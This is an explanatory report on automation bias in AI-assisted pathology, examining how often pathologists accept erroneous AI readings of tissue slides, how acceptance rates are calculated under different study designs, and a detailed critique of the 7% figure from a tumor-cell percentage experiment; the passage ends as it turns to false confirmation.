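# How often pathologists accept wrong AI readings: automation bias and missed disease

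## What the AI shows a pathologist, and how it can mislead

Pathologists who use artificial intelligence (AI) to read tissue slides sometimes accept its mistakes. Published rates range from under 1% to about 40%, depending on the task, the kind of mistake and which judgments the researchers counted. The often-quoted 7% comes from *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), in which Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues asked pathologists to estimate what share of the cells in an image were tumor cells. It does not measure how often pathologists accept an AI reading that misses a cancer.

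### The slide and the screen

A biopsy is a small piece of tissue that a doctor takes from a patient to check for disease. Laboratory staff preserve it in formalin, set it in paraffin wax, cut it into very thin slices and lay these on glass. Two dyes, haematoxylin and eosin, turn the cell nuclei blue-purple and most of the rest pink. The pathologist, a doctor who diagnoses disease from tissue, then studies the shape and arrangement of the cells and writes the diagnosis that other doctors use to decide treatment.

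A prostate biopsy usually yields 12 to 18 thin cores of tissue, and the pathologist examines each one before issuing a single diagnosis for the case. A tumor may be a small, irregular patch among healthy glands. Reporting a case takes from 20 minutes to more than an hour, according to Saraf, Teng and colleagues (2026) in *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*.

A digital slide is a high-magnification scan of the whole glass slide. The pathologist opens it on a monitor, moves across it and zooms in, much as with a microscope. Software can analyze the same file, and its output appears beside the tissue image or on top of it.

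The simplest output is a label for the slide or the case. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025), eight French pathologists read 115 biopsy slides from the throat, mostly the larynx (voice box), with and without a program that labeled each slide as no dysplasia, low-grade dysplasia, high-grade dysplasia or invasive carcinoma. Dysplasia is abnormal growth that can precede cancer, and an invasive carcinoma is a cancer that has grown into the tissue beneath. The program also showed a confidence score, marked as high or low, which it computed from the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely labels. Readers could also switch on a heatmap, a color overlay showing which regions had contributed most to the label.

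Other programs mark regions and suggest a grade. Saraf and colleagues built one that outlines suspected prostate tumor and sorts it by Gleason pattern, a scale of how far the glands have lost their normal structure. It also suggests a Grade Group from 1 to 5, which doctors use in choosing treatment. The program can detect a tumor correctly and still grade it wrong. On 150 test slides, it detected tumor in all 109 malignant ones, but its grade matched the experts' grade on only 57 of those. It graded too high more often than too low.

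AI can also estimate the percentage of cells in a sample that are tumor cells. Rosbach and colleagues showed their participants this estimate, along with marks on the cells the software had detected. Laboratories need the percentage because a genetic test is reliable only if the sample contains enough tumor DNA. A wrong estimate can make the test result unreliable, but it doesn't change the cancer diagnosis.

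Software can also sort the worklist so that suspicious cases come first. If it misses a cancer, the error may show only in the case's low position in the queue. The pathologist then reaches the case late, perhaps already expecting to find little.

### False negatives and false positives

Researchers count mistakes by comparing readings with a reference diagnosis, the answer that the study treats as correct. For the larynx slides, two specialists in head and neck pathology labeled every slide independently and then met to settle their disagreements.

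A false negative is a reading of no disease, or of disease less serious than the reference diagnosis. In one of the throat biopsies, an invasive carcinoma was growing, unusually, under a surface layer that looked normal, and the program gave the slide a less serious label. Such an error can delay treatment, and Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues cite research linking longer delays in diagnosing these cancers to worse survival.

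A false positive is the opposite mistake, in which the AI reports disease that is absent or more serious than the tissue shows. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues report that the same program labeled three slides of high-grade dysplasia as carcinoma, two of them with a high confidence score, and that the pathologists corrected all three. However, their published specificity of 92.1%, on what must have been 76 slides without carcinoma, implies six false positives (calculated from their figures), so the reported corrections may cover only half of them.

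False positives are easier to catch than false negatives because the software outlines the suspicious gland, so the pathologist can zoom in and check it. A false negative is unmarked, so the pathologist has to search the whole slide to find it, which is the work the software is supposed to shorten. A heatmap may not help, since it shows which areas contributed to the label. If the software labels a carcinoma as dysplasia, the heatmap could well highlight the dysplasia. The confidence score is somewhat more useful. All the cases in which the program and a pathologist were both wrong involved six carcinomas, and all six had low scores. But a low score applies to the whole slide and doesn't show where to look.

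Developers rely on this difference. Saraf and colleagues had their annotators mark certain borderline lesions as tumor, accepting extra false alarms and reasoning that a pathologist could review and dismiss them. The finished program wrongly flagged 3 of 41 benign slides and missed none of the 109 malignant ones. This is encouraging, but a true miss rate of up to about 3% would also be compatible with the result (calculated here at 95% confidence), and only 4 of the malignant slides belonged to the lowest Grade Group. The study also did not test whether pathologists would dismiss the program's false alarms or catch its misses, because its 11 pathologists read the slides without the program.

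Older work on computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious spots on medical images, suggests the same. Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), describes a 2001 study by Moberg in which readers showed no sign of being misled. Moberg's explanation was that the software's false alarms were easy to disregard because they generally differed from the ones people produce. The throat slides that pathologists corrected more than two decades later fit that explanation, but there were few of them. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) goes further and describes undue acceptance of automated advice as "reportedly strongest" when the advice is that a case is normal. The paper takes this from an earlier source and includes no measurement of its own.

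### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's output instead of checking for oneself, including when the output is wrong. In the usual formal definition, by Mosier and colleagues, people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions). A heuristic is a mental shortcut. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts that researchers first described the effect in aviation and later documented it in medical software. Goddard describes a 1999 laboratory flight simulation in which Skitka and colleagues gave some students an unreliable automated aid. On some tasks those students made more errors than students who had no aid, and people often followed the aid even after the researchers had warned them that it was fallible.

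The AI's output is usually right, and a pathologist who accepts it is using the software as intended, so agreement alone is not a sign of automation bias. Even a shared mistake is weak evidence of bias, because the pathologist might have made the same one without the AI.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error: commission errors, in which someone acts on wrong advice, and omission errors, in which someone fails to notice something because the system did not flag it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments with automated aids, concludes that imperfect aids lead to both, even among experts. It is less clear which is more common. Among the flight experiments that Goddard collects, one by Mosier and colleagues from 1997 found a 55% rate of omission errors and no commission errors, while two by Skitka and colleagues found more commission errors than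 omission errors.

Accepting a false negative can be either a commission error or an omission error. Suppose two pathologists open the slide with the carcinoma under its normal-looking surface, and the AI labels the slide "low-grade dysplasia". Both report dysplasia, with the same harm to the patient. The first notices irregular nests of cells below the surface and suspects cancer, but doubts herself when she sees the label. This is a commission error because she dropped a correct suspicion to follow the label. The second reads the label first, checks that the surface roughly matches it, and closes the slide. This is an omission error because he never looked for cancer.

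Not every author would classify these two cases this way. In Goddard's glossary, any error that follows false negative advice is an omission error, which would cover both pathologists. Rosbach and colleagues define a commission error as adopting incorrect output without critical evaluation, which fits the first pathologist well. A "commission rate" in one publication can therefore leave out cases that another would include.

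### Negative and positive consultations

Researchers rarely know where on a slide a pathologist looked, or what she thought before she saw the AI's label, so they compare her answers for the same slide with and without the AI's output to see whether they differ. A read is one pathologist's judgment of one slide, so eight pathologists who each judge 115 slides make 920 reads. A read is called assisted if the pathologist sees the AI's output and unaided if she doesn't.

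A negative consultation is a correct judgment changed to a wrong one after wrong advice. A positive consultation is a wrong judgment changed to a correct one after correct advice. The terms come from older studies in which doctors consulted a computer program about a case. Goddard considers negative consultations the clearest measure of automation bias. Counting every wrong answer that follows wrong advice would also include doctors who had already reached the same wrong answer on their own. Rosbach and colleagues took the measure from *Automation bias*, a review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011).

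Rosbach and colleagues treat the count of negative consultations as a measure of commission errors. That is probably too narrow, because their pathologists did the assisted read two weeks after the unaided one. A pathologist who got a slide right the first time may not remember it, and may get it wrong the second time because she searched less carefully rather than because she gave up her earlier opinion. In the larynx study, some pathologists did their assisted reads first, so their "change" from right to wrong appears only in the researchers' later comparison of the two reads. A negative consultation therefore shows that the answer was worse with the AI than without it, but doesn't show what made it worse.

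The word "negative" causes trouble here, because in medicine a negative reading is one that finds no disease. In "negative consultation" it refers to the harm done. The two meanings vary independently, as the four possible cases for a slide that either does or does not contain cancer make plain:

| | Negative consultation (right answer becomes wrong) | Positive consultation (wrong answer becomes right) |
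|---|---|---|
| **AI output is "no cancer"** (a negative reading) | The slide contains cancer. The pathologist finds it unaided, but reports no cancer when the AI's output is on the screen. | The slide is benign. The pathologist suspects cancer unaided, but correctly reports no cancer with the AI. |
| **AI output is "cancer"** (a positive reading) | The slide is benign. The pathologist recognizes this unaided, but reports cancer with the AI. | The slide contains cancer. The pathologist overlooks it unaided, but finds it with the AI. |

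One of the four cells holds cancers that a pathologist would have diagnosed correctly alone but missed after accepting the AI's wrong reading. The carcinoma under the normal-looking surface belongs in this cell, because pathologists recognized it in unaided reads and missed it in assisted ones. A rate of negative consultations that does not separate the two directions of error combines these missed cancers with benign slides that were diagnosed as cancer. When the task is to estimate a percentage, a "wrong" answer is a number on the wrong side of a cutoff, and the tissue may already be known to be cancerous.

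## How an acceptance rate is calculated

Researchers calculate the rate by dividing the number of negative consultations by a number of reads, but they differ on which reads to count. Rosbach and colleagues divided by all assisted reads, including those where the AI was right. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), an earlier study from outside pathology, equates over-reliance with the chance that people rely on an AI when it is wrong, which excludes every case where it is right. Most researchers count how often people accept false AI advice, according to *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), an earlier conference paper on the tumor cell experiment.

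### Five measures of one behavior

An invented example shows how much the acceptance rate can vary with the method of calculation. Ten pathologists each read 100 slides unaided and later reread them with an AI, for a total of 1,000 assisted reads. The AI is wrong on ten of the slides, and therefore on 100 reads. Unaided, the pathologists get 80 of those 100 right and 20 wrong. With the AI, they switch to its wrong answer on 20 of the 80 and stay wrong on the 20 they had already misread. The table shows five ways to express this, and its last column repeats the calculations for an AI that is wrong on 300 reads.

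| Measure | Calculation | AI wrong on 100 reads | AI wrong on 300 reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate per assisted read | Negative consultations divided by all assisted reads | 20 of 1,000 = 2% | 60 of 1,000 = 6% |
| Rate per AI error | Negative consultations divided by the reads on which the AI was wrong | 20 of 100 = 20% | 60 of 300 = 20% |
| Switching rate | Negative consultations divided by eligible reads, those on which the AI was wrong and the reader was right unaided | 20 of 80 = 25% | 60 of 240 = 25% |
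| Final error rate | All wrong final answers on reads where the AI was wrong, divided by those reads | 40 of 100 = 40% | 120 of 300 = 40% |
| Excess error rate | Final error rate minus the unaided error rate on the same reads | 40% − 20% = 20 points | 40% − 20% = 20 points |

The final error rate is the highest because it includes the 20 reads that the pathologists got wrong without help. The excess error rate excludes them by subtracting the unaided error rate. It equals the rate per AI error in this example only because nobody changed a wrong answer to a right one. If the pathologists had corrected 5 of their 20 original mistakes, the rate per AI error would still be 20%, but the excess would fall to 15 points.

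Three numbers determine the rate per assisted read:

rate per assisted read = e × c × s

Here e is the AI's error rate, c is the share of the AI's errors on which the reader is right unaided, and s is the switching rate. In the example, 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.02, or 2%. If the AI is wrong on 300 reads instead of 100, e rises to 0.30 and the rate per assisted read triples to 6%, even though the pathologists are no more likely to accept a given wrong reading and the other four measures do not change.

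The rate per assisted read can also be low when pathologists always defer to the AI. Suppose the AI is wrong on only 25 of the 1,000 reads, and the pathologists are right unaided on 20 of these but switch to the AI's answer every time. This again gives 20 negative consultations in 1,000 reads, or 2%, although the switching rate is now 100%. Comparing two published rates per assisted read therefore requires knowing e and c for both studies.

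Goddard's 2012 experiment gives two of the measures for the same set of answers. General practitioners made 520 prescribing decisions with a simulated advice program that was wrong on 156 of them. They made 27 negative consultations, which is 5.2% of all decisions and 17.3% of those with wrong advice. The switching rate must have been higher. The doctors were right before seeing the advice in only about half of all cases, and if that also held for the cases with wrong advice, they gave up roughly a third of their correct answers (estimated here from her figures).

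The same relation estimates missed cancers if e, c and s all come from slides containing cancer. Then e is the share of cancers that the AI calls benign, c is the share of those that pathologists would find alone, and s is the share of those that they fail to report with the AI. If an AI missed 3% of cancers and the pathologists behaved as in the example, the AI would cause them to miss 0.6% of all cancers.

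When there are more than two possible answers, researchers have to decide what counts as acceptance. Suppose a throat biopsy contains a carcinoma, which a pathologist recognizes unaided. After seeing the AI label it low-grade dysplasia, she changes her diagnosis to high-grade dysplasia. Her answer is now wrong and closer to the AI's, but does not match it. Researchers would count this as acceptance if they counted wrong answers, but not if they required agreement with the AI. For answers on a continuous scale, researchers can also measure the weight of advice, which is how far a reader moves from her first estimate toward the AI's, as a share of the distance between the two.

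### Three ways to run the experiment

In the most direct design, the pathologist reads a slide unaided, records her diagnosis, then sees the AI's output and either keeps or changes her answer, all in one sitting. Goddard's doctors answered in this way. Little time passes between the two answers and the advice is the only new information, so researchers can attribute most of the changes to it. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), an earlier study from outside pathology, participants changed their first answer in only 6 of 375 cases (2%) when the AI agreed with it, which suggests that few changes have other causes. Agreement probably made them surer of themselves, though, so people who took a second look without advice might have changed their answers more often.

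This design mostly leaves out omission errors. The pathologist has already searched the slide before the AI can influence her. In a laboratory, the label may be on the screen when she opens the slide, and she may search less because of it. In the study she has also committed to a diagnosis before seeing the label, which could make her reluctant to change it. Both effects would make the measured rate lower than the rate in practice.

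In a washout design, the pathologist reads all the slides unaided, waits long enough to forget them (two weeks in the tumor cell experiment), and reads them again with the AI's output visible from the start. The assisted read is closer to routine work, and omission errors now count. But the AI is only one of the differences between the two reads. The pathologist may be more practiced or more tired by the second read, or she may happen to look at another part of the tissue. If everyone reads unaided first, as in the tumor cell experiment, the researchers cannot separate the effect of practice from the effect of the AI. Having half the readers start with the AI balances practice across the group, but the researchers still can't tell why a particular pathologist changed a particular answer.

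The third option is to assign pathologists at random to two groups, one with the AI and one without. Each pathologist reads each slide once, so she has no earlier answer to remember or reverse. The researchers compare the two groups on the slides that the AI got wrong and, if the groups are large enough, can attribute a difference in error rates to the AI. They can't count negative consultations, because nobody knows what a pathologist in the AI group would have answered alone, but they can estimate a net switching rate by dividing the AI group's excess error rate by the share of unaided reads that were right. In the invented case, 20 points divided by 80% gives the same 25% as before.

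Goddard pooled four older trials, published between 1995 and 2009, that compared decisions made with and without computer advice. Doctors and nurses read electrocardiograms or checked drug orders. On cases where the advice was wrong, they made errors in 231 of 427 decisions (54%) with the advice and 172 of 407 (42%) without it. The difference is 12 percentage points, and the net switching rate is about 21% (both calculated here from her totals). For the same decisions, Goddard reports a 26% increase in the risk of a wrong decision, which is based on the ratio of the error rates rather than the difference between them.

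Comparing separate groups requires many readers, because differences in skill between the groups can hide the effect of the AI. When Goddard planned her experiment, she calculated from these trials that comparing two groups would require 36 doctors in each. She invited about 3,000 general practitioners and asked colleagues to pass the invitation on, and 26 doctors completed the study. There are far fewer pathologists than general practitioners, which helps explain why researchers prefer designs in which each reader serves as their own comparison.

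### Chance reversal

Pathologists sometimes change their answer when they see a slide again, even without advice, which is called chance reversal. In a washout experiment, a right answer that becomes wrong on a slide the AI misread counts as a negative consultation, even if the pathologist ignored the AI. Goddard left negative consultations out of her pooled analysis because the studies that reported them had no control condition.

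*Pathologists’ diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations* (Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues, 2017) measured how often pathologists agree with their own earlier readings of skin biopsies. Pathologists in ten US states sorted glass slides of pigmented skin lesions into five classes, from ordinary moles to thicker invasive melanomas. At least eight months later, 118 of them received the same slides in a new order, without being told they had seen them before. They chose the same class both times in 67% of 5,112 pairs of readings.

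Some of those changes were small, between neighboring classes. Asking only whether a slide shows invasive melanoma is closer to the task of finding a cancer. Pathologists working without software advice diagnosed invasive melanoma on 1,871 first reads, and on 278 of these, or 15%, they chose a less serious class the second time (calculated from the published table).

Reversal is less frequent for some other tasks. In lung cancer, pathologists estimate the percentage of tumor cells that stain for the protein PD-L1, and the result helps decide whether a patient receives certain immunotherapy drugs. Like the tumor cell task, this one has a cutoff. *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* (Bänfer, Diezko and colleagues, 2026) describes courses held in 2016 and 2017 at which pathologists scored 15 cases and scored them again the next day under new case numbers. Of 4,441 pairs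 of reads, 8.6% fell on opposite sides of the 50% cutoff and 4.1% fell on opposite sides of the 1% cutoff. Pathologists can remember a case more easily after one day than after two weeks, so reversal could be more frequent after a longer washout.

These percentages include changes from wrong to right, but only changes from right to wrong inflate a rate of negative consultations. If the pathologists were about equally accurate on both days, about half of the 8.6% went from right to wrong, or 4.3% of all reads. Across the courses, pathologists agreed with the reference score on 87% of reads at that cutoff, so about 5% of right answers would turn wrong on a second look (estimated here).

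The corrected switching rate is the measured rate minus the share of right answers that turn wrong on an unaided re-read. If the invented case came from a washout experiment with a chance reversal rate of 5%, 4 of the 80 eligible reads would have turned wrong anyway. That would leave 16 of the 20 negative consultations to attribute to the AI and lower the switching rate from 25% to 20%. With the 15% from the melanoma slides, 12 of the 20 would be chance reversals and the switching rate would drop to 10%. That 15% is too high for an average slide, since some of those pathologists were correcting a mistake. But slides that mislead software may well be hard for people too, and pathologists reverse themselves more often on hard slides.

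Chance reversal has much less effect on the excess error rate. Suppose the ten pathologists ignore the AI, and on the second look 4 of their 80 right answers turn wrong and 4 of their 20 wrong answers turn right. The researchers record four negative consultations, although the AI influenced nobody. The error rate is 20% both times, so the excess error rate is zero. The skin biopsies showed a similar pattern. A third of the answers changed class, but diagnoses of invasive melanoma only rose from 37% to 38% of reads (calculated from the same table).

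A more complete remedy is to measure the reversals directly, either by asking the same pathologists for a second unaided read after another washout period or by having a control group do both reads unaided. Rosbach and colleagues did neither, so their count of negative consultations includes an unknown number of chance reversals.

### From a test set to a clinic

Researchers usually use an "enriched" test set, which has more diseased and difficult slides than a laboratory would normally receive, so that pathologists don't have to read hundreds of ordinary slides to reach a few informative ones. In the skin study, harmless and mildly abnormal moles made up 10% of the test slides but 83% of the biopsies in a large US health plan. On the test slides, pathologists chose a less serious class than the expert panel in 42% of reads (calculated from the published counts). Elmore and colleagues weighted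 each class by how common it is in practice and estimated that pathologists underrate 9.2% of biopsies.

Enriching a study with difficult slides can change all three numbers behind an acceptance rate. The AI makes more errors on these slides, fewer pathologists read them correctly unaided, and those who do may be more willing to doubt themselves. Weighting the results would require a separate switching rate for each kind of slide, and most experiments contain too few AI errors to estimate one. Case selection also limits the estimates of chance reversal. Bänfer and colleagues used cases with scores clustered around the cutoffs, where a small change in a pathologist's score is enough to move a case to the other side.

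Some researchers plant errors by writing wrong AI outputs for slides they choose. This guarantees enough wrong advice to study, but it also means the researchers set the AI's error rate. Goddard set hers at 30%. If a real program were wrong on 3% of cases and doctors reacted to each error in the same way, her rate of 5.2% per decision would fall to about 0.5% (calculated here).

Doctors may catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. Goddard's review includes studies in which people checked a system less carefully when it was highly but not perfectly reliable. The invented case does not include this effect, since the switching rate stays at 25% when the AI's errors triple. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to recognize than the ones software really makes, which is why Rosbach and colleagues used a working program.

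Genuine errors are more realistic but often scarce. The prostate program built by Saraf and colleagues missed no cancers in testing, so its test slides could not have shown whether pathologists accept a missed cancer. Even the invented case, with 100 wrong reads, contains only ten slides that the AI misread. A switching rate of 25% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 35% if the 80 eligible reads were independent, but they are not, because each slide appears up to ten times. If all ten pathologists switched to the AI's wrong answer on the same two slides, those slides would account for all 20 negative consultations, and the switching rate on the other slides would be 0 of 60. Recruiting more pathologists would not solve this, because they would all read the same ten slides.

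## The tumor cell percentage experiment and its 7% rate

The 7% comes from a single experiment with 20 images. Rosbach and colleagues first reported it in their 2024 conference paper. Their March 2026 journal paper repeats the count and adds an analysis of how far participants moved toward the AI's number. Both papers use the same answers, so the 2026 figures also describe how people responded to research software built in 2024 or earlier.

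### Estimating tumor cells by eye

Participants looked at patches, small images cut from digital slides, and typed the percentage of cells that were tumor cells. This percentage is hard to judge by eye because it depends on the number of cells, not the area they cover. The tumor cells in these tissues are much larger than the inflammatory cells around them, so a patch can look mostly like tumor when most of its cells are something else. Counting the cells would be more accurate but takes too long for routine work, so pathologists make a quick visual estimate and often disagree widely about the same tissue.

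Twenty-eight of the 31 people who completed the first round returned for the second. They were 25 pathologists, two pathologists in training and one pathology staff member who was not a physician. Fifteen had more than 15 years' experience. Rosbach and colleagues recruited them all through an existing professional network.

The 20 patches came from three public research collections, two of breast cancer and one of colorectal cancer. Experts had marked the individual cells, which gave the researchers a reference percentage for each patch. Participants opened the patches on a web page and could zoom in, but they had no patient information and could not see the rest of the slide. Half the patches came with a ten-second countdown.

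Two weeks later, the participants estimated the tumor cell percentage in the same patches again, with the AI's estimate beside the image. They could also switch on colored dots that marked each detected cell as tumor or non-tumor. As an explanation, the page showed the tumor cell and the non-tumor cell that the AI had classified with the most confidence.

The program detected cells, sorted them into the two groups and calculated the percentage. The researchers had trained it on one of the breast cancer collections, but many of the study patches came from the other two, where the tissue and staining differed. It was highly accurate on about half the patches and made substantial errors on the rest, overestimating the percentage on some and underestimating it on others. A laboratory that had validated a program on its own slides should see fewer errors, so its pathologists would have fewer chances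 to accept one.

### Counting the switches

Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as right if it was on the same side of 25% as the reference percentage, because a sample needs 25% tumor cells for direct DNA sequencing. An estimate of 30% was therefore right for a patch with 80% tumor cells, but an estimate of 26% was wrong for a patch with 24%.

The 28 participants made 560 assisted reads. On 67 of these (12%), the participant's second estimate switched to the AI's side of the cutoff. The AI was right on 29 of these reads and wrong on 38. These 38 negative consultations are 6.8% of all 560 assisted reads, which the researchers round to 7%.

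They describe the participants as reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first estimates, since the participants did so "in only 67 instances". That conclusion depends on how often the AI and the first estimate were on opposite sides of 25%, which neither paper reports. If this happened on 100 reads, the participants switched to the AI's side two-thirds of the time, which would not suggest reluctance. If it happened on 300, they switched less than a quarter of the time.

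### Why average error fell

The AI made the estimates more accurate on average. Without the countdown, the mean distance from the reference percentage fell from 13.55 to 11.74 percentage points, and it also fell with the countdown. It may seem odd that harmful switches outnumbered helpful ones in the same data. But average error takes in every point of movement on every read, while a switch counts only if the estimate crosses 25%. An invented example with three patches has both results at once, for a reader who always settles halfway between her first estimate and the AI's:

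| Reference | First estimate | AI | Final estimate | Change in error | Effect at the 25% cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 66% | 58% | From 20 points to 12 | None, right both times |
| 45% | 60% | 48% | 54% | From 15 points to 9 | None, right both times |
| 22% | 21% | 33% | 27% | From 1 point to 5 | Right becomes wrong |

Her average error falls from 12 points to less than 9, but her only switch is harmful. Most of the improvement is on patches where no plausible estimate would have fallen below 25%.

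In the experiment, the harmful switches were often larger than the one in the table. The final estimates on those 38 reads missed the reference by an average of 23.6 points, about twice the mean for all assisted reads, for a total of roughly 900 points of error. Total error across the 560 reads still fell by about 1,360 points (both totals calculated here from the published means), so the participants must have improved considerably on the other patches.

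The published counts do not show whether the AI led to more right answers at the 25% cutoff, because they include only switches toward the AI's number. Some participants may have crossed the cutoff in the other direction, which would also affect the final tally of right and wrong answers.

### The reads behind the 7%

A switching rate would be more informative than the 7%, but neither paper gives the number of eligible reads. The papers also don't report how many of the 38 errors were too high and how many were too low. Rosbach and colleagues have published their anonymized data in a spreadsheet alongside the experiment's software, so other researchers should be able to count both.

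The published details narrow the possible rate per AI error. Every participant saw the same AI percentage for a given patch, so the AI was wrong on either all 28 reads of that patch or none. The 38 negative consultations must therefore come from at least two patches. They probably come from no more than ten, since the program was highly accurate on about half of the 20, although an accurate estimate can still fall on the wrong side of 25% if the reference is very close to it. The table lists the possibilities, all calculated for this report. Its last column applies the chance reversal rate of about 5% estimated earlier from the PD-L1 courses and assumes that every participant was right unaided, so its figures are maximums.

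| Patches with the AI on the wrong side of 25% | Reads with wrong advice | Rate per AI error | Chance reversals to expect, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56 | 68% | 3 |
| 3 | 84 | 45% | 4 |
| 5 | 140 | 27% | 7 |
| 10 | 280 | 14% | 14 |

When the AI was wrong about the cutoff, participants probably went from a right answer to a wrong one at least 14% of the time, twice the headline rate of 7%. The share of initially right answers that became wrong must be higher than that, unless everyone was right unaided on those patches.

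Chance reversals, however, would make the 7% rate overstate automation bias. Rosbach and colleagues call the 38 negative consultations errors "unlikely to occur without system input", but at a reversal rate of 5%, between a few and a third of them would have happened anyway. The share could be larger after a two-week washout period.

The data may give a rough lower limit for how often participants reversed a correct answer by chance. When a participant's first estimate and the AI's were both right but her second was wrong, moving toward the AI's number can't have taken her across the cutoff. The frequency of such reads would give this limit, which is probably too low because a correct AI estimate helps people keep a correct answer and the patches the AI got wrong may also be harder for people.

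The 7% rate is also uncertain because the sample is small. If all 560 reads were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 5% to 9% (calculated here). But the reads are not independent, because each participant contributed 20 of them, and someone who tends to defer to software may account for several of the 38.

The small number of patches matters even more. Suppose the AI was on the wrong side of 25% on five of them. Another set of 20 from the same collections might have contained three such patches, or eight, which would have changed the number of negative consultations. Allowing for this alone widens the interval to about 3% to 13% (calculated here assuming five patches). Rosbach and colleagues note that their 7% is close to the 6–11% reported in other medical specialties, but with an interval this wide, their result would also be consistent with many other rates.

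### From a high estimate to a missed mutation

Direct sequencing reads the DNA of all the cells in a sample together. A cell normally has two copies of a gene, and a cancer mutation often affects only one of them. When it does, about one copy in eight carries the mutation in a sample with 25% tumor cells, and one in 20 in a sample with 10% (both calculated here). The test is more likely to miss a mutation when fewer copies carry it.

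Suppose a sample contains 15% tumor cells. A pathologist first estimates 20%, which is a little high but still low enough for her to correctly judge the sample unsuitable for a genetic test. Then she sees the AI's estimate of 40% and settles on 30%. The laboratory runs the test and misses the tumor's mutation. The patient's doctors may conclude that the mutation is absent and rule out a drug that would have worked. In this case, the AI's overestimate leads to a false negative on the genetic test.

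An estimate that is too low could lead the laboratory to reject a usable sample, though Rosbach and colleagues consider the consequences of this generally less severe. Since the program erred in both directions, the 38 negative consultations may well include both kinds of mistake, and both count equally toward the 7% rate.

In *Five Strategies Against the AI Complacency Trap*, published in the trade magazine The Pathologist, Casu (2026) wrongly described the 7% as "a figure that represents real patients receiving wrong answers". The participants were estimating tumor cell percentages in images from public research collections, and no patient's test or treatment depended on their estimates.

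### Moving partway toward the AI

The pathologist in the example did not copy the AI. Her final estimate of 30% was as far from the AI's 40% as from her own 20%, yet it counts as a negative consultation in the same way as if she had typed 40%. The weight of advice measures how far she moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI estimate − first estimate)

For her, the weight is (30 − 20) ÷ (40 − 20) = 0.5. The weight is 0 if a reader keeps her first estimate and 1 if she adopts the AI's. It is negative if she moves away from the AI's estimate and greater than 1 if she goes past it.

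She needed to move only a quarter of the way to the AI's estimate to reach the cutoff, from 20% to 25%. If her first estimate had been 5%, she would have had to move more than half of the way. The number of negative consultations therefore depends on how close the first estimates were to 25%, as well as on how much the readers trusted the AI. According to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite, people typically move about 30% of the way toward advice from others. That would have taken her to 26%, so a reader who starts near the cutoff can end up with a negative consultation even with ordinary caution.

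The researchers used a modified version of the weight that always lies between 0 and 1, and found an average of 0.51. This version doesn't distinguish between moving toward the AI's answer and moving away from it. If the pathologist had gone from 20% down to 0%, away from the AI's 40%, her modified weight would be 0.33, while the original formula gives −1. A reader who ignores the AI but gives a slightly different answer two weeks later also gets a score above zero. So 0.51 is probably too high an estimate of the AI's influence.

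The journal paper's second method is a regression that finds which weighting of the participant's first estimate and the AI's estimate best predicts the final one. Over all 560 reads, the weights were 0.55 for the participant's own estimate and 0.44 for the AI's. Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has been given. But giving the AI nearly half the weight was not foolish in itself, because the AI was, if anything, slightly more accurate than the participants. Its estimate was closer to the reference than the participant's first estimate on 297 reads and further away on 234.

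A sensible reader would still give it less weight when it was wrong. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis separately for good and bad advice:

| Reads | Weight of own first estimate | Weight of the AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All 560 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| AI closer to the reference than the reader (297) | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| AI further from the reference than the reader (234) | 0.64 | 0.30 |

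Part of the contrast in the table would appear even if everyone had ignored the AI, so not all of it shows that participants could tell good advice from bad. By definition, the first estimate was relatively poor in the 297 reads. A poor estimate tends to move closer to the reference on a second look. If the AI's estimate is also near the reference, the participant's estimate moves closer to that too, and the regression counts the improvement as the AI's influence. Rosbach and colleagues caution that such weights are hard to interpret when reader and adviser have the same information, as they did here.

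The weight of 0.30 given to bad advice is better evidence that the AI influenced readers. In those cases the reader's first estimate was already closer to the truth than the AI's, so simply looking again would not usually move the reader toward the AI's estimate. Participants gave bad advice less weight than their own judgment, but they did not disregard it, since the 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.37 is well above zero.

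That was enough to cause errors at the cutoff. The fitted equation for bad advice is:

final estimate = 2.23 + 0.64 × first estimate + 0.30 × AI estimate

With a first estimate of 20% and an AI estimate of 40%, it predicts a final estimate of 27%. For a reader who starts at 20%, an AI estimate of about 34% would be enough to move the final estimate past 25% (both calculated here). These are averages, and experience, confidence and time pressure were associated with how much individual participants relied on the AI.

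An earlier Swiss study of the same task, published in 2023, found that an imperfect AI estimate can also help. At a national slide seminar, 69 pathologists estimated the percentage of tumor cells in ten regions of colorectal cancer tissue, chosen for their variety. They then estimated the same regions with a program that colored the predicted tumor cells and gave a percentage. With the program, their estimates differed less from one another and were closer to the reference values, which experts had established by counting cells.

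The improvement persisted in regions where the program was slightly off, which makes sense if pathologists' own estimates are often further off. A pathologist who would have missed by 15 points benefits from moving toward a number that misses by 4. The finding does not extend to large errors like those behind many of the 38 negative consultations. The pathologists also had no washout period. Rosbach and colleagues later took some of their patches from the Swiss images, and their results for bad advice suggest that readers also move toward a number less accurate than their own.

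### Mistakes that the AI confirms

The 7% does not include false confirmation, in which a participant is wrong unaided, sees an AI estimate that is wrong in the same direction, and stays wrong, because that participant had no right answer to give up. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) looked for false confirmation in the answers of the same 28 participants in an earlier companion paper, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*.

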